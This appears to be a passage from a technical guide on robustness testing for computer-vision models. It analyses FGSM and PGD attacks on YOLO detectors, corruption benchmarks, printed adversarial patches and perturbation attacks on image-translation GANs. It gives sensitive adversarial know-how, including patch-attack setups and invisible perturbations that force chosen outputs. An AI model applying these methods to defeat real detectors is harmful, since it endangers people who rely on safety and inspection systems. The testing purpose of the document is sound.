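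YOLOv4's baseline is suspicious too. *YOLOv7* (Wang, Bochkovskiy and Liao, 2022) lists a YOLOv4 of almost the same size at 49.7 mAP on 640-pixel images, compared with 28.2 here. Different weights may account for some of the gap. Apostolidis and Papakostas warn that low clean scores may make the losses of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 look smaller, but the same applies to YOLOX after resizing.

### Why PGD did less damage than FGSM

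PGD did less damage than FGSM to each of the 42 models at ε = 0.1. One likely reason is the step size, which Apostolidis and Papakostas set to 0.1 at every intensity. Torchattacks, another open-source attack library, defaults to a step of 2/255 for a limit of 8/255, a quarter of the limit.

For ε up to 0.05, a step of 0.1 is at least twice the limit, so a single step can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each step therefore overwrites the previous ones, and the final perturbation depends only on the last gradient. Ten such steps amount to one FGSM step that uses the gradient of an already distorted image. At ε = 0.1, a value that moves up in one step and down in the next returns to where it started. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full ε, so it makes a larger overall change in this case.

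FGSM can transfer better than PGD even when the PGD settings are good. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) explains that an attack with many steps tends to overfit to the surrogate, exploiting peculiarities that the target does not share. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) found the same advantage for FGSM in attacks on malware classifiers. However, *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) found that the many-step attack transfers better once it has enough steps. The YOLO comparison can't separate the effect of the PGD settings from the effect of transfer. Repeating it with more steps, each of size ε/4, would help.

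Both attacks were probably weak. At ε = 0.1, FGSM lowered YOLO11x's score by 6.5 points, hardly more than the 6.2 points it lost to random Gaussian noise in the same study. For YOLOX-X, the noise lowered the score by more points than FGSM did. The study doesn't give the severity of the noise, so it may have been larger than the FGSM perturbation, but an attack should normally do far more harm than noise of similar size.

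Attacks of similar intensity also did much more damage in other tests. In the 2025 comparison, FGSM at ε = 0.03, or 7.65 out of 255, lowered YOLOX-L's mAP by 0.8 points, or 2.3%. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, OSFD, also a transfer attack and limited to a change of about 7 before resizing, reduced the same type of model's mAP by 84.3%. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), FGSM at ε = 0.04 lowered a YOLOv8 detector's precision from 0.73 to 0.38 and its recall from 0.68 to 0.46. The YOLOv8 models in the 2025 comparison lost at most 4.0 mAP points at ε = 0.05. The images and scores differ between these tests, but the gaps are too wide to treat the 2025 figures as a measure of what a capable attacker could do.

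### Results on degraded images

The six corruptions give better evidence about YOLOX because its starting score was normal. The table shows how many points of mAP each corruption cut from the score on the original, unresized images, and the average of the six losses as a share of that score.

| Model | Fog | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Defocus blur | Motion blur | Average share lost |
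|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 16.3% |
| YOLOv4 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 18.3% |
| YOLOX-X | 0.9 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 11.3% |
| YOLOv9-e | 1.1 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 12.2% |
| YOLO11x | 1.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 14.4% |
| YOLO11n | 4.0 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 15.0 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 20.6% |

YOLOX-X had the smallest average relative loss of all 42 models. Under impulse noise, which drastically changes scattered pixels, it scored 42.2 mAP and YOLO11x scored 40.4, although YOLO11x had started 3.6 points higher. However, YOLOv9-e had the highest average score across the six corruptions, 48.8 compared with 45.3 for YOLOX-X. Someone who expects noisy images has some reason to consider YOLOX, but YOLOv9-e looks at least as good.

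Model size had a different effect under corruptions than under attacks. Pixelation lowered YOLO11n's score by 5.6 points and YOLO11x's by 10.3, and the larger model also lost a greater share of its score. Apostolidis and Papakostas suggest that large models learn to use fine detail, which pixelation removes. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

The original corruption table includes FGSM and PGD results that the text describes as having ε = 0.01, but the values are for ε = 0.1, as the table's caption states. Someone who followed the text would think that a change of 2.55 out of 255 lowers YOLO11n's score by 12.1 points, when it actually lowers it by 0.3. The table also lists the unresized mAP as the clean score for every column, but the attack losses are measured from the resized score. Dividing YOLOX-X's FGSM loss by the listed clean score therefore gives 8.4% instead of the correct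 12.1%.

### Does SimOTA explain YOLOX's results?

Apostolidis and Papakostas think YOLOX's robustness may come largely from SimOTA, a rule used only in training to choose which candidate boxes are trained to detect each true object. SimOTA scores every pairing of a candidate and an object by how well the class and position match. It then selects the few best-scoring candidates for each object, with the number varying from object to object.

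They reach this explanation by elimination. YOLOX made five main changes to YOLOv3: separate branches for class and position, stronger data augmentation, no preset box shapes, several candidates per object, and SimOTA. Later YOLO versions share the first four but showed larger drops, which leaves SimOTA. They present SimOTA as a potential key factor within a combination of features, not as a proven cause.

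The argument depends on YOLOX being clearly more robust, but under attack it was not when the drops are measured in relative terms. Its advantage on corrupted images still needs explaining, but a process of elimination can identify the cause only if the list of differences between the models is complete. Training schedules, image preparation or chance variation between training runs could also matter.

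The argument also depends on SimOTA being more distinctive than it is. According to *YOLOv6* (2022), early versions of YOLOv6 used SimOTA, but the developers switched to a method called TAL because it gave better accuracy and SimOTA slowed training. According to Wang and colleagues, YOLOv7 also uses the detector's own predictions to choose which candidates to train on. It still lost 9.3 points to FGSM, so choosing candidates this way is evidently not enough to make a detector robust.

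A direct test would be to train the same model with and without SimOTA, then attack each version using gradients from its own weights. *YOLOX* (2021) reports that adding SimOTA raised AP from 45.0 to 47.3 on clean images. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind for attacked images.

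## Testing with degraded images and printed patches

Image corruptions and printed patches are the perturbations most likely to reach a working camera. Dirt, failing lamps and fast-moving parts degrade images without an attacker, and anyone who can reach the scene can stick a printed patch there. An attacker who wants to alter individual pixels needs access to the image file, the camera, the network or the computer. An L∞ limit such as 8/255 does not suit corruptions or patches, so the tester has to describe their strength in another way.

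### The standard corruption benchmark

Most corruption tests for detectors follow *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, which Claudio Michaelis and colleagues published in 2019. They degraded standard test photographs with 15 corruptions:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, motion, zoom and frosted-glass blur
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

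Every corruption has five severities, which gives 75 degraded copies of each image. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the detector's score over all of them. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides that average by the clean score:

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

Here P(c, s) is the score, usually mAP, for corruption c at severity s. A detector with 50 mAP on clean images and an mPC of 30 has an rPC of 60%, or a relative drop of 40%. The detectors that Michaelis and colleagues tested kept only 30–60% of their clean performance.

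Averaging across corruptions can hide a serious weakness. A detector that scores 50 mAP on 14 of the corruptions and 5 on motion blur still has an mPC of 47, even though it would be a poor choice for use above a fast conveyor belt. mPC also includes snow and frost, which don't occur indoors. A tester should report each corruption separately and use mPC only for comparison with published results.

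*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR all lost accuracy steadily, and at similar rates, as COCO images were degraded more severely. Corruptions from robustness benchmarks usually reduced accuracy more than distortions designed for research on image quality, which tend to leave the shapes of objects intact. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) found that COCO-trained models were most robust to changes in brightness and mild blur, and less robust to noise and strong blur, which remove fine detail. This is a problem for crack detection, which depends on that detail.

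*OD-VIRAT* (2025) reports mPC for five sizes of YOLOX on surveillance images, using four corruptions at all five severities. The largest model had an mPC of 41.1 overall and 28.9 on small objects, while the smallest had 15.7 and 11.2. Since mPC also depends on clean accuracy, this gap does not by itself show that larger models resist corruption better.

### Matching the severity to the site

The benchmark's severity levels don't correspond to specific conditions on a factory floor. In its code, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 20 and 97 levels out of 255. A well-lit industrial camera may have noise of only a few levels, so even the mildest setting can be far noisier than any image the detector will process in use.

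The same severity can also affect detection differently on images from different cameras. *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark for infrared images, found that noise had a larger effect on one of its two datasets because that dataset's original images were already low quality. Its summary scores use severity 5 for the higher-quality dataset and severity 2 for the lower-quality one.

A better approach is to measure the site. The readings below are invented examples for the bolt camera.

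| Condition | Measurement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Photograph the same motionless bolt twice, subtract one image from the other, and divide the standard deviation of the result by √2 | 4.2 / √2 = 3.0 levels |
| Motion blur | Belt speed × exposure time × pixels per millimetre | 500 mm/s × 0.002 s × 4 = 4 pixels |
| Focus | Photograph a sharp black-and-white edge, count the pixels between 10% and 90% of the brightness change, and divide by 2.56 | 5 / 2.56 = 2.0 pixels (standard deviation of the blur) |
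| Light | Record the pixel value of a grey card every day | 150 with new lamps, 95 with old ones |

Repeating the measurements over several weeks, including a night shift and the day before cleaning, gives a usual value and a worst value for each condition. The clean test images already contain the usual noise, so the tester should add only enough to reach the worst value. The variances of independent noise sources add, so raising the standard deviation from 3 levels to 5 takes added noise of √(5² − 3²) = 4 levels. This is a fifth of the noise that the benchmark adds at severity 1.

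Brightness needs a conversion because most cameras don't store pixel values in proportion to the light. With the usual gamma of about 2.2, a drop in pixel value from 150 to 95 means (95/150)^2.2, or 37%, of the light remains. Multiplying the pixel values by 0.37 would make the test image much too dark.

The tester should add noise and blur to the full-size frame, before the software shrinks it. Shrinking a 1280 by 720 frame to half its width and height turns a 4-pixel blur into a 2-pixel blur, and averaging each group of four pixels into one halves independent noise. If the tester added the measured amounts after resizing, the noise and blur would be about twice as strong as in real conditions.

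Corruptions often occur together. When the lamps dim, an automatic camera lengthens its exposure or amplifies the signal, which adds blur or noise. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) plots the accuracy of YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11 against severity for one degradation at a time. Testing them separately helps identify causes, but a site test should also include the combinations that occur there. After testing the worst measured conditions, the tester can keep increasing the severity until the detector misses too many cracks. The safety margin is the difference between that severity and the worst measured value.

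### Motherboards and gearbox parts

Published industrial tests rarely relate their corruptions to measurements of this kind, and several use few images. In *BoardVision*, Hill and Solaiman (2025) trained YOLOv7 to find screws, fans, scratches and assembly defects on computer motherboards. They tested it on 45 images with 365 labelled objects, then repeated the test with the images mirrored, sharpened, brightened and darkened. The number of missed objects in the table was calculated from their recall figures.

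| Images | Recall | Objects missed (of 365) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.956 | 16 |
| Mirrored | 0.953 | 17 |
| Sharpened | 0.934 | 24 |
| Brighter | 0.951 | 18 |
| Darker | 0.959 | 15 |

Sharpening made the detector miss eight more objects, while the other changes made a difference of one or two. Many cameras sharpen images internally, so a changed camera setting could have a similar effect. The test reveals little about rare defects. Only 58 of the 2,860 objects in the whole dataset are loose screws, so a test set with the same mix would contain about seven. The paper also does not state how much brighter or darker the images were, so the results cannot be compared with lighting logs from a real production line.

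Faster R-CNN degraded less than YOLOv7 in Hill and Solaiman's figures, although they write that it degraded more. Its recall started much lower than YOLOv7's, at 0.718, but never fell below 0.710. Its largest loss was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for YOLOv7.

In *Snap, Segment, Deploy*, Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe their wearable assistant, which recognises gearbox parts with YOLO11n. They photographed 196 real assembly scenes and applied ten corruptions to each at one moderate severity. With the originals, this gave 2,156 images, but only 196 independent scenes. They name only eight of the ten corruptions.

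In one of its example images, noise like that of a camera at a high ISO setting made every detection disappear. In another, a corruption too slight to notice made the detector confuse similar parts. The paper gives no score for each corruption, so readers can't tell how often these failures happen. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the basic detector had a mAP above 0.95 on synthetic validation images but only 0.20 on the test images. The results table doesn't show whether the test images were clean or corrupted. Much of the gap probably comes from training on artificial scenes, a problem that an engineer should fix before studying the effect of moderate blur.

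### Searching for a harmful stain

A tester can search for small changes that cause a failure instead of applying a fixed list of corruptions. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that unscrews old laptops. Its tool, PROBE, adds one soft-edged coloured spot to each image. Seven numbers describe the spot: its two coordinates, its radius (8 to 80 pixels), how quickly it fades, and its effect on red, green and blue (up to 48 levels out of 255 each).

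PROBE starts with 40 random spots. It then combines and modifies them over 500 generations, favouring small, faint spots that lower the detector's confidence or shift its boxes. The search needs only the detector's output, so it also works on an exported model that gives no usable gradients. It runs the detector 20,000 times per image, which takes 100 seconds at 5 milliseconds per run.

Isaku and colleagues tested three YOLO11 models on 802 images from the models' training data, repeating each search ten times. They also used 25 images that none of the models had seen. The table shows the share of final spots that caused a failure.

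| Training data of the model | Images searched | PROBE | Random spots | PROBE on the 25 new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 331 | 26.3% | 9.9% | 42.9% |
| Screws and similar objects | 400 | 23.3% | 6.4% | 37.3% |
| Screws, similar objects and fixtures | 71 | 10.4% | 1.5% | 15.2% |

PROBE searches for harmful spots, while a real stain can land anywhere, so its failure rates are not the chances of failure in daily use. The random column is closer to the rate of accidental failures, although real stains and reflections are distributed differently from random coloured spots. The two PROBE columns suggest that testing on training images makes a detector look more robust than it is. All three models failed more often on new images, but 25 images are too few to measure the difference precisely.

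When they failed, the first two models mostly gave objects the wrong class, while the third mostly misplaced its boxes. All three rarely missed objects completely. Counting only missed screws would therefore have left out most of the failures, even though a robot that mistakes an empty hole for a screw can damage a laptop.

The search also found weaknesses that had not yet caused a failure. Among the spots that left the model's answer correct, 17.8% changed the first model's confidence by more than 0.05, compared with only about 1% for the third model. A tester can use these shifts to compare two models when failures are too rare for a comparison.

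### A covered hand at the saw

Generic noise and blur don't reproduce many of the conditions in a workshop. Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting*, give gloves, sawdust and glare as examples. Their tool, SemProbe, uses an image generator to repaint part of a real photograph, then runs the detector on the new version. They demonstrated it on a YOLOv10 model that detects hands near the blade of a circular saw, so that the machine can stop in time.

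| Change to the image | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hand in a cut-resistant glove | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Motion blur on the hand | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Heavy sawdust | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Low light | −0.12 | −0.20 |

The detector missed many more hands when they were gloved or when there was sawdust, so a tester who tried only motion blur would have wrongly concluded that it was robust. The tool's main advantage over a standard benchmark is that it covers these situations.

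The figures are hard to use because Steckhan and colleagues give neither the number of images nor the recall before the change. A drop of 0.27 could mean 27 hands out of 100 or about 5 out of 20. Repainting can also distort the hand or leave traces that confuse the detector. To check for this, a tester could ask the generator to repaint the same area as an ordinary bare hand and measure how much recall falls. The tester could also photograph a few real gloves and some sawdust to see whether the generated images give similar results.

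### How a patch test differs

The pixels in a patch can have any value, so its strength depends on its size and position rather than on ε. Testers should give the patch's size relative to the object as well as the image, because a patch that covers 8% of the image may cover only a small part of a lorry or hide a bolt completely.

The patch must leave the crack visible so that the test has a clear correct answer. Even then, any strange object can disturb a detector, so the tester should also test a harmless print of the same size in the same place as a control. Only the drop in detection performance beyond that caused by the control is due to the adversarial pattern.

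A printed patch also has to work despite the changes that printing and photography introduce. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and the pattern's appearance in a photo varies with distance, angle and light level.

### PADetBench's simulated streets

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to test every pattern under identical conditions. They tested 23 published attacks, including patches and patterns that cover a whole car, on 48 detectors. In the main experiments, they rendered 7,200 images for each pattern, covering every combination of 3 objects, 10 weather conditions, 16 viewing directions, 5 distances and 3 locations. As controls, they rendered the same scenes with no pattern and with random noise.

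The table shows mAP for vehicles at an IoU threshold of 0.5. ACTIVE, a pattern that covers the car, was among the strongest attacks in the benchmark.

| Detector | Normal car | Random pattern | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 88.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| YOLOv6 | 90.7 | 82.4 | 74.7 |
| YOLOv7 | 90.6 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| YOLOv8 | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 |
| YOLOX | 90.8 | 76.6 | 68.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 |

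YOLOv7 lost 14.4 points with ACTIVE and 13.2 with a random pattern used as a control, so the adversarial design accounted for only 1.2 points of the loss. On Faster R-CNN, it accounted for more than 23.

Lian and colleagues count the YOLO series among the more robust detectors. However, they reused existing patterns instead of computing new ones for each detector, so most of the results show how well old patterns transfer. The results also depend heavily on the test conditions. When they removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant cars, the ACTIVE pattern was highly effective, lowering YOLOv7's score from 93 on the normal car to 41, compared with 85 for the random pattern.

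A factory camera has a fixed position and steady lighting, so its conditions are closer to the easier set. An attacker can design a patch for one distance and one light level, so the weak results across all weathers should not reassure factory operators.

Patterns worn by people reduced recall much less in the simulator. For each of ten patterns, the median loss across the 48 detectors was between 0% and 7% of clean recall. The effect depended on coverage. The AdvTexture pattern lowered the CornerNet detector's score from 87 to 74 when it covered the person's whole surface, but only to 81 when it did not.

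### Digital and printed results from 2026

Patches usually look much stronger in digital tests than after printing. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchBandit, which chooses a patch's position, pattern and size using only the detector's scores. An attack counts as a success if the patch lowers the confidence of the image's top class by at least 0.25 and to no more than 0.10. PatchBandit succeeded in 77.5% of digital tests on YOLOv5.

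The success rate on YOLOv5 rose from 48.2% with a fixed patch of 80 by 80 pixels (3.7% of the image) to 71.1% with one of 160 by 160 pixels (14.8%). The adaptive version did better than both, with a median patch size of 8.3% of the image, because it could enlarge the patch when a small one failed.

Some of the paper's other figures conflict. The median number of queries for the same YOLOv5 attack is 1,079 in one table and 49 in another, so it's unclear how much access an attacker would need. For Faster R-CNN, the paper reports an 89.7% success rate but a typical confidence drop of 0.075, even though an attack must lower confidence by at least 0.25 to count as a success.

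MohajerAnsari and colleagues then printed a patch for a bottle and took four test pictures. Without the patch, YOLOv5 recognised the bottle with more than 90% confidence.

| Picture | Distance and angle | Top prediction with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original bottle | 40 cm, 0° | chair, 0.59 |
| Original bottle | 50 cm, 10° | TV monitor, 0.35 |
| New bottle 1 | 54 cm, 0° | bottle, 0.41, wrong box |
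| New bottle 2 | 54 cm, 0° | bottle, 0.81, wrong box |

On the two new bottles, the detector still gave the right class with far more than 0.10 confidence, so the patch failed the paper's standard for digital patches. It could have met that standard in at most two of the four pictures. Four pictures can show that a printed patch sometimes works, but they are too few to estimate how often it works or how much weaker it is than the digital version.

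*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports a larger physical test of the pedestrian patch TriPatch. Volunteers wore a 24 by 24 cm print at three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (−30°, 0° and 30°), with 20 trials for each combination. The patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres, and most consistently when the person faced the camera. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of 86%. The paper describes 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, but many security cameras are much further from the people they film, and the test did not cover those distances.

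Subtracting TriPatch's physical success rate from its digital mAP also doesn't give the gap between digital and physical performance, because the two scores measure different things. The digital test uses the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer, so every detector starts at 100%, and the 6.95% that remained for YOLOv9 is not comparable with ordinary mAP. To measure the gap, a tester should photograph the scene without a patch and insert the patch digitally, then photograph the scene with the printed patch in the same position and apply the same definition of success to both patched images.

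### A patch test for the bolt camera

The bolt camera needs fewer test conditions than a street camera because its distance is fixed, but bolts arrive at different rotations and the lamps age. A reasonable plan would use three patch sizes, two positions (on the bolt away from the crack, and on the belt beside it), three light levels from the site log, and four rotations, which makes 72 combinations. The camera would photograph each combination 20 times with the adversarial patch and 20 times with a control print made from the same colours in random order, for a total of 2,880 pictures.

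The 20 pictures should show different cracked bolts, because photographing one bolt 20 times mostly measures camera noise. The tester should record the share of cracks missed with each print, using the factory's confidence cut-off, and compare the results for each combination. An average over all 72 could hide one position and light level at which the patch works nearly every time, which an attacker who can watch the line would choose.

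## Testing GANs that turn one image into another

An image-to-image generator has no single correct output, so a tester measures how far a perturbation moves the output from the one the generator normally gives:

max over δ of ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack loop is the same as for detectors, except that it needs a random start. When δ is zero, the two outputs are identical, so the distance between them is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, which gives the attack no direction. PGD starts from a random point within the limit, but with FGSM the tester has to add a tiny random change first.

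The number of steps also matters more than for a classifier. For a small perturbation δ, the output changes by roughly Jδ, where the matrix J describes how each output value responds to each input value. The gradient of the squared size of this change is 2JᵀJδ. Multiplying a pattern by JᵀJ strengthens the parts that the generator amplifies most. Each step repeats this, so a single step from a random start only begins to bring out those parts.

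Yeh tried basing the attack's loss on the discriminator, which had been trained to recognise bad images, but this worked poorly on CycleGAN and pix2pix models. Yeh suggests that by the end of training, the discriminator's gradient reflects only the subtle differences that still separate generated images from real ones. Random noise did not disrupt the outputs either.

### When an output counts as disrupted

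In 2020, Ruiz and colleagues ran what was probably the first systematic comparison, using four generators. They counted an output as disrupted if its L2 error relative to the normal output was at least 0.05. The many-step results below are for 20 steps of size 0.01 with I-FGSM, which is PGD without the large random start.

| Generator and task | Test images | ε | Disrupted, one step | Disrupted, 20 steps | Average error, 20 steps |
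|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, hair colour, gender and age | 50, with 5 edits each | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 1.525 |
| pix2pixHD, label map to street photograph | 50 | 0.05 | 96% | 100% | 1.110 |
| CycleGAN, horses and zebras | 100 | 0.05 | 21% | 100% | 0.242 |
| CycleGAN, photograph to Monet painting | 100 | 0.05 | 22% | 100% | 0.802 |
| GANimation, facial expressions | 50, with 80 edits each | 0.05 | 0% | 34.9% | 0.046 |
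| GANimation, facial expressions | 50, with 80 edits each | 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 0.098 |

Attacking CycleGAN with 20 steps disrupted every image, so a tester who tried only FGSM would wrongly conclude that it resists most attacks. The samples are small, though. Fifty successes out of 50 are consistent with a true success rate of about 94%, and the 250 attacks on StarGAN used only 50 different photographs.

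The "L2 error" in these results must be the mean squared difference per pixel value. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average absolute error, but for CycleGAN's horses under FGSM the L2 error is 0.040 and the average absolute error is 0.133. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as the results suggest, the error threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a typical change of about 28 levels out of 255. On a 0-to-1 scale, it corresponds to about 57 levels, so a tester who copies the threshold without its pixel scale may require a change twice as large.

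The threshold can also exaggerate differences. When Ruiz and colleagues doubled ε for GANimation, the average error roughly doubled, from 0.046 to 0.098, but the share of disrupted images rose from 34.9% to 93.9%, evidently because many outputs had been just below the threshold. Reporting the distribution of errors along with the share above 0.05 would show this.

GANimation's apparent robustness has two other likely causes. It generates a mask that selects the parts of the photograph to replace, so the rest changes little. The error is also averaged over the whole picture, so if only a tenth of it changes, the error in that tenth has to reach 0.5 for the average to reach 0.05. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (Baek, Seo and colleagues, 2026) lists five later papers that use a masked version of the score.

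The other likely cause is that the attack stopped too early. In a separate test at ε = 0.05, Ruiz and colleagues disrupted 68.7% of GANimation's outputs with 80 steps of PGD, compared with 30.4% with 20 steps. Even 80 steps did not find the worst case. Switching to a different editing instruction at each step while computing the perturbation disrupted 75.6% of outputs, compared with 68.7% when using only the correct instruction. Using a single wrong instruction disrupted 45.7%.

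The attack's target also affects the error, but only when the attack takes enough steps. On StarGAN, I-FGSM, which takes several steps, reached an average error of 1.57 when it pushed the output away from its normal version and 0.34 when it pushed the output towards a black image. With FGSM, which takes one step, the error was 0.34 in both cases.

An attacker does not need a generator's weights if the generator returns images on request. In the follow-up study *Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations*, Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) first attacked a few photographs by trial and error and extracted the patterns shared by the resulting perturbations. They then tried these patterns on new photographs, keeping each one that moved the output in the desired direction. The method disrupted StarGAN in all 1,000 attacks, using an average of 313 queries per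 attack. The first stage took another 16,147 queries.

For GANimation, the attack tried to make the network return the photograph unchanged, so it succeeded when the error fell *below* a threshold. It needed 393 queries on average to get below 0.005 but only 83 to get below 0.01. Success rates and query counts are therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the goal.

### The vulnerability index

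Choi and colleagues took a different approach that needs no threshold. They tested 16 models for colouring, deblurring, denoising, enlarging and translating images, counting each direction of three CycleGAN pairs separately. The main tests used ε = 8/255. Their vulnerability index is

VI = PSNR of the attacked input / PSNR of the attacked output

where PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares each attacked image with its normal version, and a lower value means more damage. If an attack leaves the input at 30 decibels and the output at 15, the index is 2. Random noise gave values near 1, meaning that input and output deteriorated about equally.

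Decibels are logarithmic, so an index of 2 does not mean the damage doubled. A gap of 15 decibels means the squared error grew by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. The typical change in a pixel value went from 8 levels to 45.

| Input PSNR | Output PSNR | Vulnerability index | Gap | Growth in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 15 dB | 2.0 | 15 dB | 32 times |
| 45 dB | 30 dB | 1.5 | 15 dB | 32 times |
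| 40 dB | 20 dB | 2.0 | 20 dB | 100 times |
| 20 dB | 10 dB | 2.0 | 10 dB | 10 times |

The first two generators amplify the perturbation equally but have different indices. The last two rows show that dividing one logarithm by another can also hide a difference, since an index of 2 can mean a hundredfold or a tenfold increase. Subtracting the two PSNR values avoids the problem, because the difference depends only on the amplification. A tester should report both values and their difference. Choi and colleagues plot the two values separately in their appendix.

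Yeh's "distortion score" also divides logarithms. It divides the logarithm of the output's squared distance by the logarithm of the input's, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero. The formula works only when both squared distances are greater than 1, as they usually are when the tester adds up the squared changes over all pixels. Averaging the changes instead makes both logarithms negative, and an attack that ruins the picture scores zero. But adding them up makes the score depend on image size, and Yeh used both 256 by 256 and 512 by 512 images. If the squared change per value is 0.01 in the input and 0.1 in the output, the score is 0.30 for the smaller size and 0.26 for the larger.

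### Why GAN training can amplify a perturbation

The clearest comparison by Choi and colleagues is between SRResNet and SRGAN, two networks that enlarge small pictures. Both have the same structure and were trained on ImageNet photographs, but SRGAN's training also included a discriminator. The same attack degraded SRGAN's output more.

The reason is probably what each training loss rewards. A small picture doesn't contain enough information to determine the fine detail of a large one. A network trained only to minimise pixel error does best by averaging the plausible details, which looks smooth. A discriminator would classify that smoothness as fake, so SRGAN learns to produce sharp texture from faint cues in the input. A perturbation also consists of faint cues, so SRGAN turns it into texture too.

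This comparison covers only one pair of networks, and GAN training is not the only factor that affects vulnerability. Among the CycleGAN models, the one that turns apples into oranges was the least vulnerable and the one that turns horses into zebras was the most, although both have the same structure and training method. Choi and colleagues explain that the apple model mostly finds red areas and recolours them, whereas other models rely on texture, which a small perturbation can change more easily. The denoising models resisted the attacks because they had learned to remove faint patterns.

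The attack may not have been as strong as possible. It took 50 steps of ε/50, which add up to ε, so a pixel value that changed direction even once could not reach the limit. Larger steps might have raised the index for some models.

The ranking also depends on how damage is measured. The translation models look more vulnerable than the enlarging models under PSNR, but the order reversed when Choi and colleagues used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, instead. They say this is because attacks on translation models alter the picture's content, such as its textures, while attacks on enlarging models add something like noise, which people find more annoying. Altered content is also harder to notice, so the more dangerous model may get the better SSIM score.

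### The faint signal in CycleGAN's images

CycleGAN has a weakness that comes from its training loss. F turns aerial photographs into maps, G turns the maps back into photographs, and the loss penalises differences between a photograph x and its reconstruction G(F(x)). In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found that G restored details it should be unable to recover from a map, such as the colour of a roof and the position of each tree. One aerial photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed plain grey there, but the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places.

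F had hidden the details in the map as a pattern too faint to see. Chu and colleagues made it visible by strongly increasing the contrast within small areas. They then measured how fragile it was by adding random noise to generated maps and comparing the reconstructions, averaging over 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256 damaged the reconstructions nearly as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels changed together, had much less effect, so most of the hidden information must be in fine detail.

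Training produces this behaviour because the loss has the same form as an attacker's objective. An attacker who wants G to output a particular photograph x* searches for a map y that makes ‖G(y) − x*‖ small. CycleGAN's training adjusts F to make ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ small, so F learns to produce inputs that make G output x. Training also adjusts G to reduce this loss, which makes G more sensitive to faint patterns. Chu and colleagues observed that the perturbation needed to force a convincing image shrank during training.

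A ruined reconstruction is harmless to most users, who never translate a picture back. The sensitivity of G is more serious, because someone who supplies a map to such a generator could decide what the resulting picture shows. Chu and colleagues could make G produce an aerial photograph of their choice by adding an invisible pattern to virtually any map.

*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) found the same problem in two other translation models, UNIT and a version of MUNIT with an added cycle loss. In one example, CycleGAN labelled a car in a video-game frame as building and tree but still reconstructed the car perfectly from the hidden pattern, so a good reconstruction is no evidence of a good translation.

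A tester can use two measurements. The first replaces every colour in a generated label map with the nearest colour found in real label maps, which erases the hidden pattern, and records how much the reconstruction error rises. The second adds increasingly strong noise before reconstruction and adds up the resulting changes in the reconstruction. Higher values are worse for both.

| Model | Game frames: rise in error | Game frames: noise sensitivity | Aerial photographs: rise in error | Aerial photographs: noise sensitivity |
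|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 21.8 | 251 |
| UNIT | 6.4 | 362 | 19.6 | 528 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 2.5 | 245 | 21.4 | 687 |

On game frames, UNIT's error rose little when its colours were restored to the standard set, but the model was still very sensitive to noise. A small rise may mean that the reconstruction was already poor, so a tester should use both measurements. UNIT and MUNIT also translated the game frames less accurately than CycleGAN.

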